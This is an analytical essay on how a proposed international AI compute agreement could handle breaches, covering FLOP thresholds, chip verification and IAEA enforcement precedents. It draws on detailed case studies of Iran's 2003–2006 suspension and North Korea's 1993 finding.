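# Enforcement or voluntary suspension: how an international AI compute agreement could respond to a breach

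## What a compute agreement would limit, and how treaty bodies judge a breach

An international compute agreement is a proposed type of treaty in which states would limit how much computing power (compute) anyone under their jurisdiction may use to train AI systems. The treaty would need an organisation with inspectors to check what members do and a governing board of member states to decide how to respond to a breach. Suppose the inspectors find several thousand AI chips in a building that a member never declared. The member denies having trained anything forbidden there and offers to switch the chips off during talks. The board can declare a breach and start enforcement, or accept the offer and postpone the declaration.

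Governments have faced that choice several times over nuclear programmes but not over AI chips, because as of late November 2026 no binding international agreement on compute is in force. The United States and China have agreed to a "super intelligence" dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also have an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, which the US Treasury Secretary described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither step limits chips or training. In September 2026, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards for advanced AI and verify compliance, modelled roughly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United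 States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign, as The Tribune noted in *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*.

### Why proposals limit chips

An AI developer needs data, skilled researchers, good algorithms and compute. Inspectors can count the chips that provide compute, because chips are physical objects, but they can do little about an algorithm or a dataset, which anyone can copy in minutes.

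*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement, starting with the chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires access but no new technology. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because hidden sites may be hard to detect and partly because so few firms can make advanced AI chips that monitoring can begin at the factory. Large clusters are also easier to trace because they are expensive enough to leave a trail of orders and loans. The big cloud companies had issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026 by the September summit, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly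 relevant N-2 problem*.

The agreement also needs a limit that members must not exceed, and proposals often set it in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, get approval for it, or not start it.

The total is the number of chips multiplied by the peak operations each can perform per second, the fraction of that peak they actually reach, and the number of seconds they run. An Nvidia H100, which analysts often use as a standard unit for measuring computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak in training work. At 40 per cent of peak, 5,000 H100s perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 58 days. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with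 more than that total pose systemic risk, and a full draft treaty on superintelligence sets its own thresholds.

In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify the entries. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors would check this by converting those hours into FLOP. On the figures above, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so an operator with that many hours missing from the register has not ruled out a run of that size.

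Governments worry about what an AI system can do, but the size of its training run is only a rough guide to that. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed threshold permits more capable systems every year. A developer can also split one run across many modest sites. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could join such a run, and they conclude that inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. They add that future agreements may have to cover the training that follows the main run, or the everyday use of finished models.

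The board may have to judge the undeclared cluster on incomplete evidence. Inspectors who find 5,000 hidden chips can prove that the member failed to declare them, but may not be able to prove what the chips computed, especially if nobody kept a register. Nuclear inspectors have long had a similar difficulty with uranium.

### From the inspectors' report to enforcement

People designing such a treaty usually start from the IAEA. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes some proposals for a new body that would monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Wasil warned against copying the IAEA blindly, partly because the bombs of 1945 gave governments a shared view of the nuclear danger, and they have no such view of AI.

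The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states which renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't use their nuclear material to make bombs. Each of those states signs a safeguards agreement that gives inspectors access. The inspectors are part of the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff under a director general, and the IAEA's Statute forbids the staff to take instructions from any government. The 35-member Board of Governors makes the decisions about states. Thirteen states hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference of all members elects the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). Each governor has one vote, and decisions on matters other than the budget normally require a simple majority of those present and voting.

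Article XII.C of the Statute lays down the path of a case:

1. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board.
2. The Board decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If so, it calls on the state to put matters right at once.
3. The Board reports the noncompliance to all members, to the UN Security Council and to the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds vote.

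The penalties in the last step are mild. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Jakob and Klymova, 2025) explains that the power to compel a state lies with the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply and can authorise military force. The paper also explains that any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure. Diplomats usually call the handover to the Council a "referral", but *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) points out that the legal texts use only "report".

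The veto has already weakened enforcement against chemical weapons. Wasil recounts that after the chemical weapons body suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, stricter measures stalled in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. The United States and China, the states that matter most to a compute agreement, also hold vetoes as permanent members. An agreement that copied this last stage of enforcement unchanged could therefore never use the Council to compel either of them.

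The earlier steps are nearly automatic on paper, because Article XII.C uses "shall" for each of them, but Findlay writes that no case has followed the prescribed process. A director general may try to settle the matter with the state before telling the Board. The Board may receive a report of noncompliance and do nothing, or ask for more inspections. It reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and the Council took this as a signal not to act. Governors dislike referring a fellow member to the Security Council, and some want to give the state a chance to explain itself. The safeguards agreements support these governors by requiring the Board to give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance.

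The Board also decides how quickly to act. Goldschmidt, who broke Article XII.C into steps in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), noted that the last three can be taken one after another or all together. The Statute sets no deadline for reporting to the Security Council. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, found that the report had followed the finding of noncompliance within days in every case but one. More recently, the Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Council until September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The resolution still explicitly backed a diplomatic settlement, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

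### A breach without a fixed definition

IAEA members have never agreed on what noncompliance means. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, interprets it as a material breach, one that goes to the purpose of the treaty, and looks to paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement for the test. That paragraph lets the Board report a state when the agency cannot confirm that all of the state's nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, even if inspectors have not found a bomb. The agreement also refers to diversion to "purposes unknown", which covers material whose intended use nobody can establish. Carlson does not think this permits the Board to presume guilt. The usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, and the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation the state offers.

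A compute treaty with a clause like paragraph 19 would let its board act if millions of chip-hours were unexplained, even without proof that a forbidden run had taken place. Without such a clause, a member could keep no records and then challenge the inspectors to prove that one had.

Jenkins writes that in practice the Board has asked a more political question, whether the breach has implications for international peace and security. It has not demanded proof, but it has given great weight to evidence of concealment or deliberate failure to declare material, and to grounds for suspecting that a state wanted the capacity to make weapons. In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly produced small quantities of fissile material, which can fuel a bomb, and that some authorities had apparently tried to hide part of the work. The government said it had not known about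 the experiments, which had stopped. The Board saw no sign of a weapons plan, and it expressed concern but made no finding.

Because of such cases, even the number of noncompliance cases is disputed. Findlay counts eight up to 2016, including South Korea and Egypt. Carlson counts only formal findings and lists six up to 2022.

South Korea may also be the closest precedent for a first compute case, in which a company or laboratory builds a cluster, the government says it did not know, and someone switches the machines off before the board meets. The board could reasonably excuse this once. It would have less reason to do so if the training run had already finished, because switching off the chips does not remove a model that already exists.

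Experts disagree about whether a tighter definition would help. Carlson wants members to agree on a common understanding, since the whole system could lose its credibility if rulings are inconsistent. An international commission on non-proliferation went further in 2009 and urged the IAEA to keep essentially to technical criteria, leaving the political consequences to the Security Council. Jenkins considers a precise definition risky because governors reluctant to act could argue that a dangerous breach fell outside the wording, and no drafter can foresee every breach. He also values the room that discretion leaves for diplomacy.

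A FLOP threshold would answer part of Carlson's complaint, because a run above it is a breach regardless of intent. But the threshold decides a case only when inspectors know how much compute the run used. For a hidden cluster with no records, the board would again have to rely on judgement, and it could then bargain by offering to withhold a declaration of breach. It could not make that offer if it had to declare every breach immediately.

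### Promises and orders

In such a bargain, the accused member offers to suspend the disputed activity voluntarily, with no legal duty to keep it halted. A binding order would impose that duty. Its authority comes from the treaty itself or from a body that can issue binding orders, such as the Security Council.

The difference between a binding order and a voluntary suspension matters when a member restarts its chips. If the suspension was voluntary, the member has broken a promise, but the board still needs a majority and has only the original evidence, which is now older. Restarting in defiance of a binding order is a new violation, which inspectors can prove by showing that the chips are running, without reopening the dispute over what they computed earlier.

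Binding orders do not guarantee obedience, though. The Security Council banned uranium enrichment in Iran, and Findlay notes that Iran had indicated from the outset that it would never accept such limits. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, the purposes of enforcement include deterrence, punishment, and bringing a violator back into compliance. If a board mostly wants to restore compliance, a pause that the member has its own reasons to keep may achieve more than an order it ignores.

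The timing of a suspension also changes the bargain. In November 2003, after Iran offered to suspend enrichment, the IAEA Board held back a finding against it. A suspension agreed before a finding leaves no formal breach on record and keeps the case out of the Security Council. The board can use the threat of a finding as leverage only while enough governors would still vote for one.

Once the board has found a breach, a pause counts as the first part of the correction it has demanded. The two sides can still bargain over the report to the Council and over penalties, but not over whether a breach occurred. If the member restarts, the board can go straight to the next step. However, the member has less reason to offer a pause, since the finding it hoped to avoid already stands.

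## Iran, 2003 to 2006: a finding deferred in return for a suspension

In November 2003, the IAEA Board deferred a finding of noncompliance against Iran, although inspectors had just reported that the country had done undeclared nuclear work for about two decades. The Board made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had ended part of its suspension.

Less than one per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. To enrich uranium, a state first processes ore into a powder called yellowcake, then converts the powder into a compound called UF4, and converts that into a gas, UF6. Centrifuges spin the gas at high speed to concentrate the U-235. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't forbid enrichment under inspection,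 but Iran had hidden much of its work.

### From the June report to the Tehran declaration

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran then admitted importing 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds in 1991 without telling the IAEA. On 6 June 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, reported that Iran had failed to declare material, facilities and activities. On 19 June the Board issued a statement, rather than a resolution, encouraging Iran not to put nuclear material into its test centrifuges at Natanz. Iran put material into them six days later.

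The governors were firmer in September. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), they gave Iran until the end of October to account fully for its past work and called on it to suspend "all further uranium enrichment-related activities". They also asked ElBaradei for a November report that would let them draw "definitive conclusions".

Iran's leaders thought they would be referred to the Security Council whatever they declared. A complete account of their nuclear activities would reveal enough for a referral, and an incomplete one would violate the resolution. Hassan Rouhani, who took charge of the negotiations that autumn and later became president, described this problem to an Iranian policy council. In *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, Rouhani (2005) recalled that concealment was also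 failing. China and Russia had reported their dealings with Iran to the agency, which had also obtained a student's dissertation describing a secret test.

Iran therefore looked for governments that would protect it if it disclosed everything. The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany came to Tehran on 21 October 2003. In the Tehran declaration, Iran promised to disclose its past work and to sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. It also agreed to voluntarily suspend all enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA". Reprocessing extracts plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel. According to Rouhani, the ministers promised in return to resist American pressure for a referral.

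### A resolution without the word "noncompliance"

ElBaradei reported on 10 November that Iran had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared facilities. He added that he had so far found no evidence linking the hidden work to a weapons programme, and American officials attacked that statement.

The Board could have treated this as noncompliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. Instead, in its resolution of 26 November 2003, the Board strongly deplored Iran's "past failures and breaches" of its obligation to comply with the safeguards agreement. This was very close to a finding of noncompliance, but the Board avoided that word, which would have started the process of referring Iran to the Security Council. It also "welcomed" the suspension and asked Iran to keep to it. In paragraph 8, the Board warned that if further serious failures came to light, it would meet immediately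 to consider "all options at its disposal".

Paragraph 8 failed its first test within months. In December 2003 Libya gave up its own weapons programme and identified the middleman who had supplied it. That exposed Iran's purchase of drawings for a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2, which Iran had left out of its supposedly full account. In March 2004 the Board deplored the omission but did not refer the case. It had not said in advance which failures would count as serious or what would follow, so the governors could decide each time that it was not yet time to act.

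Their restraint came partly from their different aims. The United States believed Iran was secretly building a weapon and wanted the case in the Security Council. According to Kerr's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*, American officials argued that the Statute required a referral. Rouhani recalled that Australia, Japan and South Korea supported them in November 2003.

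Britain had taken part in the invasion of Iraq that March, and France and Germany had opposed it, but all three governments now wanted to settle the Iranian case without another war. But their long-term hope was close to the American one. Two European diplomatic sources told Kerr in 2004 that only a complete end to Iran's production of nuclear fuel would be a satisfactory guarantee of peaceful intent.

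Russia and China preferred to keep the case at the IAEA in Vienna. Russia was building Iran's first power reactor at Bushehr and expected to supply the reactor's fuel, so it had both commercial and security reasons to oppose Iranian enrichment. In extracts published by USIP as *Rouhani in his own words*, Rouhani complained that the Russians told him Iran could not have the fuel cycle and build confidence at the same time. He found China's position softer, though China had promised nothing.

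Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing states, held many of the Board's seats. They worried that a rule made for Iran could later limit their own nuclear programmes. The November resolution accommodated them by recognising every state's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and by calling the suspension voluntary. ElBaradei had called Iran's decision to suspend "a welcome and positive development". He wanted Iran to keep cooperating with his inspectors, who still had to check whether its new account was true.

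Delay suited most of these governments for the moment. The United States could not easily win a referral while its closest allies opposed one, and it settled for the threat in paragraph 8.

### What the first suspension left out

The Tehran declaration left the IAEA to define "suspension", but Iran supplied its own definition in a letter its ambassador delivered on 10 November 2003. The IAEA's *Iran to Sign Additional Protocol and Suspend Uranium Enrichment and Reprocessing* (2003) summarises the letter. A year later, Iran and the three European states agreed in Paris on a longer list of activities to suspend. The IAEA's *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France* (2004) contains that list. The two texts compare as follows.

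| Subject | Iran's letter, 10 November 2003 | Paris Agreement, 15 November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Work with centrifuges | "all activities on the site of Natanz" | "assembly, installation, testing or operation", at any site |
| Making centrifuges | Not mentioned | No manufacture of centrifuges or their components |
| Imports | No "enrichment-related items" | No centrifuges or their components |
| Conversion | No production of "feed material for enrichment processes" | No "tests or production at any uranium conversion installation" |
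| Plutonium | "Reprocessing", without details | No separation work, and no building or running of a separation installation |
| Duration | Not stated | While negotiations on a long-term agreement continue |

Both lists follow a general promise to suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, and the word "specifically" introduces each list. The dispute was over whether the general promise or the list determined what Iran had to suspend. Iran followed the list. Rouhani said Iran suspended what the resolution required "but not more than that".

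The first list named a site, Natanz, while the second named activities. Under the first, a workshop in Tehran could still make centrifuge parts, just as an AI developer that promised to stop all activity at one data centre could keep installing chips at another. The first list was wider, however, in covering all activities at Natanz, including construction, and all enrichment-related imports.

The conversion clause caused the most trouble. Centrifuges are fed UF6 gas, so a promise not to produce "feed material" arguably permits every step up to UF4. It also leaves room to dispute whether a test counts as production. Iran began testing the lines of its conversion plant at Isfahan in March 2004 and had made 40 to 45 kilograms of UF6 by June, according to the IAEA's report of 15 November 2004. Inspectors had warned that tests on this scale amounted to producing feed material. Iran replied that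 its suspension did not cover UF6, although its ambassador's letter had appeared to include it.

Iran extended the suspension twice, in letters of 29 December 2003 and 24 February 2004. The February letter followed talks with the Europeans in Brussels and added the manufacture of components and the assembly and testing of centrifuges to the suspended activities. But private workshops kept making components under existing contracts.

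Each side thought the other had broken the bargain. Rouhani said the Europeans had committed to getting Iran off the Board's agenda in June 2004. Instead, the Board criticised Iran's cooperation that month, in a resolution the Europeans had drafted. According to MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, Iran argued that Europe had defaulted and that its own commitment had only ever been temporary. Rouhani blamed American opposition but conceded that the start of work at Isfahan had contributed.

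Iran then resumed making and assembling centrifuge parts. In August it began a much larger test at Isfahan, to convert 37 tonnes of yellowcake into UF4. In September the Board regretted that the suspension "fell significantly short of the Agency's understanding" of what Iran had promised. The Board could not call the restart a violation, because the suspension had no legal force.

### The Paris Agreement

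The Europeans could now credibly threaten Iran, and told it that without a new suspension they would support the American effort to refer it to the Security Council. Iran signed a suspension agreement in Paris on 15 November 2004, ten days before the Board was due to meet, and agreed that inspectors should confirm the suspension before the meeting. Peter Jenkins, who later defended the Board's discretion over findings, was one of the four ambassadors who sent the text to the IAEA.

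Iran had its own demands. The agreement states that the suspension is "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". The Europeans recognised Iran's rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, agreed to resume trade talks once inspectors had verified the suspension, and promised to support Iran's bid to begin negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization. They also agreed that ElBaradei should report to the Board "as he considers appropriate". According to Kerr, this partly met Iran's wish to keep its programme off the agenda of every meeting.

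The most valuable European promise, not to refer Iran to the Security Council, does not appear in the text. A senior EU diplomat told RFE/RL that Europe made this commitment in return for an end to enrichment-related work. A diplomat who spoke to Kerr said it applied only while the suspension held, and the British foreign secretary said publicly that the Europeans kept the right to support a referral. Iran therefore had written confirmation that it could legally resume the suspended work, but its protection from referral depended on what diplomats had told each other.

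Two exceptions tested the new definition almost at once. Shortly before the Board met, Iran asked to keep up to 20 sets of centrifuge components for research and development, so ElBaradei could tell the governors on 25 November only that he had verified everything else. In The Independent's *EU tries to hold Iran to nuclear weapons deal*, a Western diplomat called the 20 machines "not technically significant". The diplomat was probably right about their output, but a small set of machines is useful for learning how to run a larger one. Iran had fed nuclear material into no more than 19 centrifuges in its 2002 tests.

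Hardliners in Tehran wanted to keep the exemption (AFP 2004), but Iran dropped it on 28 November and agreed to put the components under IAEA surveillance and not to test them. Inspectors installed cameras the next day, and ElBaradei (2004) announced in his *Statement to the Board of Governors* that all the measures needed to verify the suspension were in place. The dispute centred on the word "testing", which did not appear in Iran's letter of November 2003.

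By 14 October 2004 Iran had fed 22.5 tonnes of a 37-tonne batch of yellowcake into the Isfahan plant, which had produced about 2 tonnes of UF4 and 17.5 tonnes of uranium in intermediate products and waste. The Paris text forbids "all tests or production" at such a plant and has no provision for material already inside it. The parties still let Iran finish the batch, on the ground that the plant had to reach a safe and stable condition, provided that Iran stopped at UF4. Iran announced in May 2005 that it had converted all 37 tonnes.

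Kane (2006) reports in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran* that 110 tonnes of UF6, enriched to 90 per cent, could supply about ten nuclear weapons. Yellowcake is about 85 per cent uranium by weight and UF6 about 68 per cent, so 37 tonnes of yellowcake could become some 46 tonnes of UF6, enough for about four weapons before losses. The agreement kept this material out of the centrifuges but let Iran bring it to within one chemical step of UF6, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

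Nuclear Engineering International reported another allegation, from unnamed diplomats, that Iran was rushing to produce UF6 in the week between the signing and the start of the suspension on 22 November. Whether or not the allegation was true, announcing a start date for a suspension gives the suspending party a reason to speed up production before that date.

When the IAEA Board met, the United States asked for a statement of the consequences if Iran broke the agreement, which one American official called a "hard trigger". A European diplomat said other members would not have accepted all the American demands. On 29 November 2004, the Board adopted its sixth resolution on Iran in less than 15 months. It stressed the importance of the suspension and asked ElBaradei to report any lapse, but did not specify any consequences.

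### The restart and the two votes

In the talks that followed, the two sides never agreed on what the suspension was for. The Europeans wanted it to lead to a permanent end to enrichment, but Iran's foreign ministry had said within a week of the signing that a permanent halt was "not negotiable". On 5 August 2005 the three governments and the EU proposed a long-term agreement. The proposal, circulated by the IAEA (2005), offered Iran an assured supply of reactor fuel and economic cooperation if it made a binding commitment not to produce fuel itself. Iran rejected the proposal and restarted conversion at Isfahan on 8 August, within days of Mahmoud Ahmadinejad becoming president.

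Conversion under inspection was legal, and Iran had promised to halt it only while negotiations continued. On 24 September 2005 the Board nevertheless made the finding it had deferred in 2003, deciding by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, that Iran's failures and breaches constituted noncompliance under Article XII.C. Venezuela voted against. Russia and China abstained, as did South Africa, Brazil and most other non-aligned governors, although India voted in favour.

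The governors based the finding on the failures in ElBaradei's report of November 2003. They had therefore had enough evidence for 22 months, but used it only when Iran ended its voluntary suspension. This gave Iran's supporters a reasonable argument that the Board was using old failures to punish Iran for lawfully restarting the suspended work. A board that makes its finding first and negotiates the response afterwards avoids this objection.

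The September resolution also left open the date of the report to the Security Council. In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA seals at Natanz and said it would resume research on enrichment. Russia and China then agreed with the other permanent members of the Council that the Board should report the case, on condition that the Council took no action until March. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to three to report it, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and five countries abstaining.

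Iran responded by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol and resuming enrichment. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to 3.5 per cent. In July the Council passed a resolution demanding that Iran suspend enrichment, as the UK government recounts. The resolution made the suspension binding, but Iran refused to comply.

### What Iran gained during the talks

Rouhani gave the best-known evidence that Iran used the negotiations to advance its programme. According to extracts published by USIP, he told the policy council that Iran had halted work only where it had no technical problems left to solve. He said technicians were installing equipment at Isfahan while he talked with the Europeans in Tehran, and that a "calm environment" had let them finish the work. He also said Iran had increased its centrifuges from about 150 to about 500 and could reach 1,000.

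USIP dates Rouhani's speech to mid-2005, but Kane dates it to Ramadan 2004, between 15 October and 14 November. The text supports Kane's date, because Rouhani ends by telling his listeners to get ready to break their fast. If so, he spoke before the Paris Agreement and was describing the looser suspension of 2003 and 2004. The speech therefore doesn't show that Iran evaded the stricter suspension under that agreement.

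He was also defending himself to officials who thought he had conceded too much, so he had reason to exaggerate what the talks had achieved. The inspectors' reports support his account of Isfahan, but they also record a halt that he played down. The table compares his claims with those in the reports.

| Part of the programme | Autumn 2003 | During the suspension and by August 2005 |
|---|---|---|
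| Isfahan conversion plant | Unfinished | In operation, with 37 tonnes of yellowcake converted to UF4 |
| Centrifuges | About 150, by Rouhani's count | About 500 by autumn 2004, by his count |
| Test plant at Natanz | Line of 164 centrifuges almost installed | Shut down from November 2003 |
| Main plant at Natanz | Under construction for more than 50,000 centrifuges | Still without centrifuges |
| Uranium mine at Gchine | Not yet producing | Mining since July 2004, with 40 to 50 kg of yellowcake from a test |
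| Inspectors' access | Safeguards agreement | Safeguards agreement and, voluntarily, the Additional Protocol |

Iran therefore removed one obstacle to enrichment while another remained. In 2003 it had centrifuges but no domestic supply of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), the gas they enrich. By August 2005 it had a plant designed to convert 200 tonnes of uranium a year into UF6, so it could start enriching much sooner once it decided to. Rouhani had predicted that Iran would need only "a few months" after the suspension to reach 3.5 per cent enrichment. About two months after resuming enrichment, Iran announced that it had reached that level.

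The halt at Natanz still delayed Iran's work. Iran had planned to start installing centrifuges in the main plant in early 2005, once tests in the smaller plant had confirmed the design. Inspectors visited the smaller plant on 11 October 2004 and found that Iran had not run the line of centrifuges since its shutdown. The tests could not resume until 2006, and the first machines went into the main plant in 2007, about two years later than planned. Technical faults may have caused some of that delay, but Iran could not look for them while the line was shut down.

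Iran also gained politically. It had expected a referral to the Security Council in November 2003, and Rouhani hoped to delay it by a year. The referral came after a little more than two years. He said that the United States had been "at the height of its pride" in 2003 and that Iran was not yet ready to face the Council. Iran used part of that time to prepare the public and the economy for sanctions, though he admitted the economic preparations were going badly.

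### Would a finding in 2003 have worked better?

In *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, Nima Gerami and Pierre Goldschmidt (2012) criticise the delay. Goldschmidt headed the agency's inspectors until 2005, so he was judging a case he had handled. They argue that a finding in 2003 could have made the suspension binding. The Board would have reported Iran to the Security Council, which could have ordered Iran to keep enrichment and conversion halted until inspectors had finished. A restart at Isfahan would then have violated a Council resolution, with no need to dispute what a voluntary letter meant.

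The timing supports them. By Rouhani's count, Iran had a third as many centrifuges in 2003 as it had a year later. It also had no working conversion plant, and its leaders feared the Council more than they did in 2006. Rouhani also undermined the claim that the Board had to withhold a finding to get the suspension. He said Iran's leadership had decided beforehand to sign the protocol, disclose its past nuclear activities and suspend part of its programme, even without a European deal.

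But in the same speech he said he had told the three ministers that Iran would "choose a different path" if they did not promise to resist a referral. Both statements suited him. The first showed his critics that he had given up nothing extra, and the second made the European promise look like a victory. So the speech cannot show whether Iran would have suspended after a finding.

Defenders of the delay cite the Iraq war. Seven months before the Tehran declaration, the United States had invaded Iraq, which it accused of hiding forbidden weapons, after the case had gone before the Security Council. European governments feared that referring Iran to the Council could lead to war there too. The Council might also have done nothing, since Russia and China could veto any order and neither had yet agreed even to a referral.

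The defenders can also point to what the inspectors learned. On the day of the Tehran declaration, Iran gave the IAEA a letter disclosing a secret laser enrichment programme and conversion experiments it had denied. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, letting inspectors visit uranium mines and mills in 2004. The agency called this access timely. Iran withdrew the extra access two days after the February 2006 vote.

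The Council's order did not stop Iran, which also counts against the critics. They can answer that by 2006 Iran had built much more of its programme and so had much more to protect. The disagreement depends on whether Russia and China would have supported a binding order in 2003 and whether Iran would have obeyed one while its programme was still small, and the record does not settle either point.

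The Board made mistakes that it could have avoided without referring Iran to the Security Council. It accepted Iran's suspension in November 2003 before the two sides had agreed on its scope, and a year later it again failed to specify what would happen if Iran restarted. The Paris Agreement's list of suspended activities, which included uranium conversion and centrifuge manufacturing, would have been much more useful in 2003, before Iran began testing the conversion lines at Isfahan.

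### Libya, South Korea and Egypt

The Board could have taken a middle course with Iran, as it did with Libya. After Libya renounced its weapons programme and admitted years of secret nuclear work, the Board formally found it in noncompliance on 10 March 2004, but praised its cooperation and had the case reported to the Security Council "for information purposes only". Three days later, at the same series of meetings, the Board adopted a resolution on Iran that deplored the missing P-2 drawings but made no finding of noncompliance.

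The same formula would have put Iran's breaches on record without asking the Council for sanctions. Only a further Council decision could have made the suspension binding. But the formula would have spared the Board the awkward finding of 2005, when it responded to Iran's restart of suspended work by declaring a breach from years earlier.

Iran might well have refused an information-only report to the Security Council. It wanted to keep its case away from the Council altogether, and once the Council had a report, the United States could have pressed the Council to act. Libya had little reason to worry about that after handing over its equipment. Rouhani said the Libyans had told the British and Americans everything "from A to Z", and he did not want Iran to follow them. An information-only report suits a member that has given up the disputed capability, but it is harder to offer to one that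 wants to keep the capability and restart it later.

The Board's restraint towards Iran also affected how it could treat smaller offenders. South Korea's secret experiments had produced a fraction of a gram of enriched uranium and less than a gram of plutonium. In one experiment, scientists had enriched uranium to 77 per cent, close to weapons grade. On 26 November 2004, at the meeting where it accepted Iran's second suspension, the Board closed South Korea's case with a statement by the chair. It could hardly have found South Korea in noncompliance over such small amounts while sparing Iran, which had concealed far more for far longer.

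In February 2005 ElBaradei reported that Egypt had also failed to declare uranium and small experiments with it. The Board discussed the report in March and again closed the matter without a finding or resolution. Goldschmidt has criticised the South Korean and Egyptian outcomes as bad precedents, based more on politics than on the safeguards agreements. South Korea was an American ally and, by Rouhani's account, had joined the push to send Iran to the Security Council in 2003. When the Board finally ruled against Iran in September 2005, Iranian diplomats could name two states that had also hidden nuclear work without a finding against them.

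## North Korea, 1993 to 2006: a freeze on one route while another advanced

On 1 April 1993, before anyone had offered a suspension, the IAEA Board found North Korea in noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council. The agency had formally demanded access to two suspected sites less than two months earlier. The Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In October 1994 the United States promised fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. The freeze lasted about eight years, during which North Korea began work on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb.

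Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons, and reprocessing then separates it from the used fuel. North Korea had a small reactor and a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

### A finding based on refused access

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and let inspectors take samples of the plutonium and the liquid waste. The composition of both depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the samples matched neither each other nor the fuel history North Korea had declared. This suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium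 than it admitted, though the agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

The agency suspected that two sites at Yongbyon held waste from undeclared reprocessing. In September 1992 its officials briefly visited one of them and saw a one-storey building under military control. The agency later received information that the building had another level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit, arguing that the site was military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts and that military sites were not exempt.

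On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then director general, requested a special inspection. Safeguards agreements allow one when a state's information is inadequate and inspectors need to go beyond the places they routinely visit. The Board backed the request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. The Board made its finding anyway. China and Libya voted against it, and Pakistan, India, Syria and Vietnam abstained (Whitaker, 1993, *Pressure on Pyongyang increases*).

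The Board based the finding on North Korea's refusal to allow access that the safeguards agreement required, and added that the agency could not verify that all nuclear material had stayed out of weapons. It did not claim to have found a bomb or hidden plutonium. A compute board could likewise rule against a member that kept inspectors out of a suspected data centre, provided the treaty gave them a clear right to enter.

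### From the Security Council to a private bargain

In resolution 825 of 11 May 1993, the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. The resolution did not impose sanctions. The Independent reported that China and South Korea opposed them and that North Korea said it would treat them as "a declaration of war". In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. For the next year it let inspectors service their cameras and seals but did not allow full inspections. Blix told the Board in December 1993 that this limited access no longer gave any meaningful assurance.

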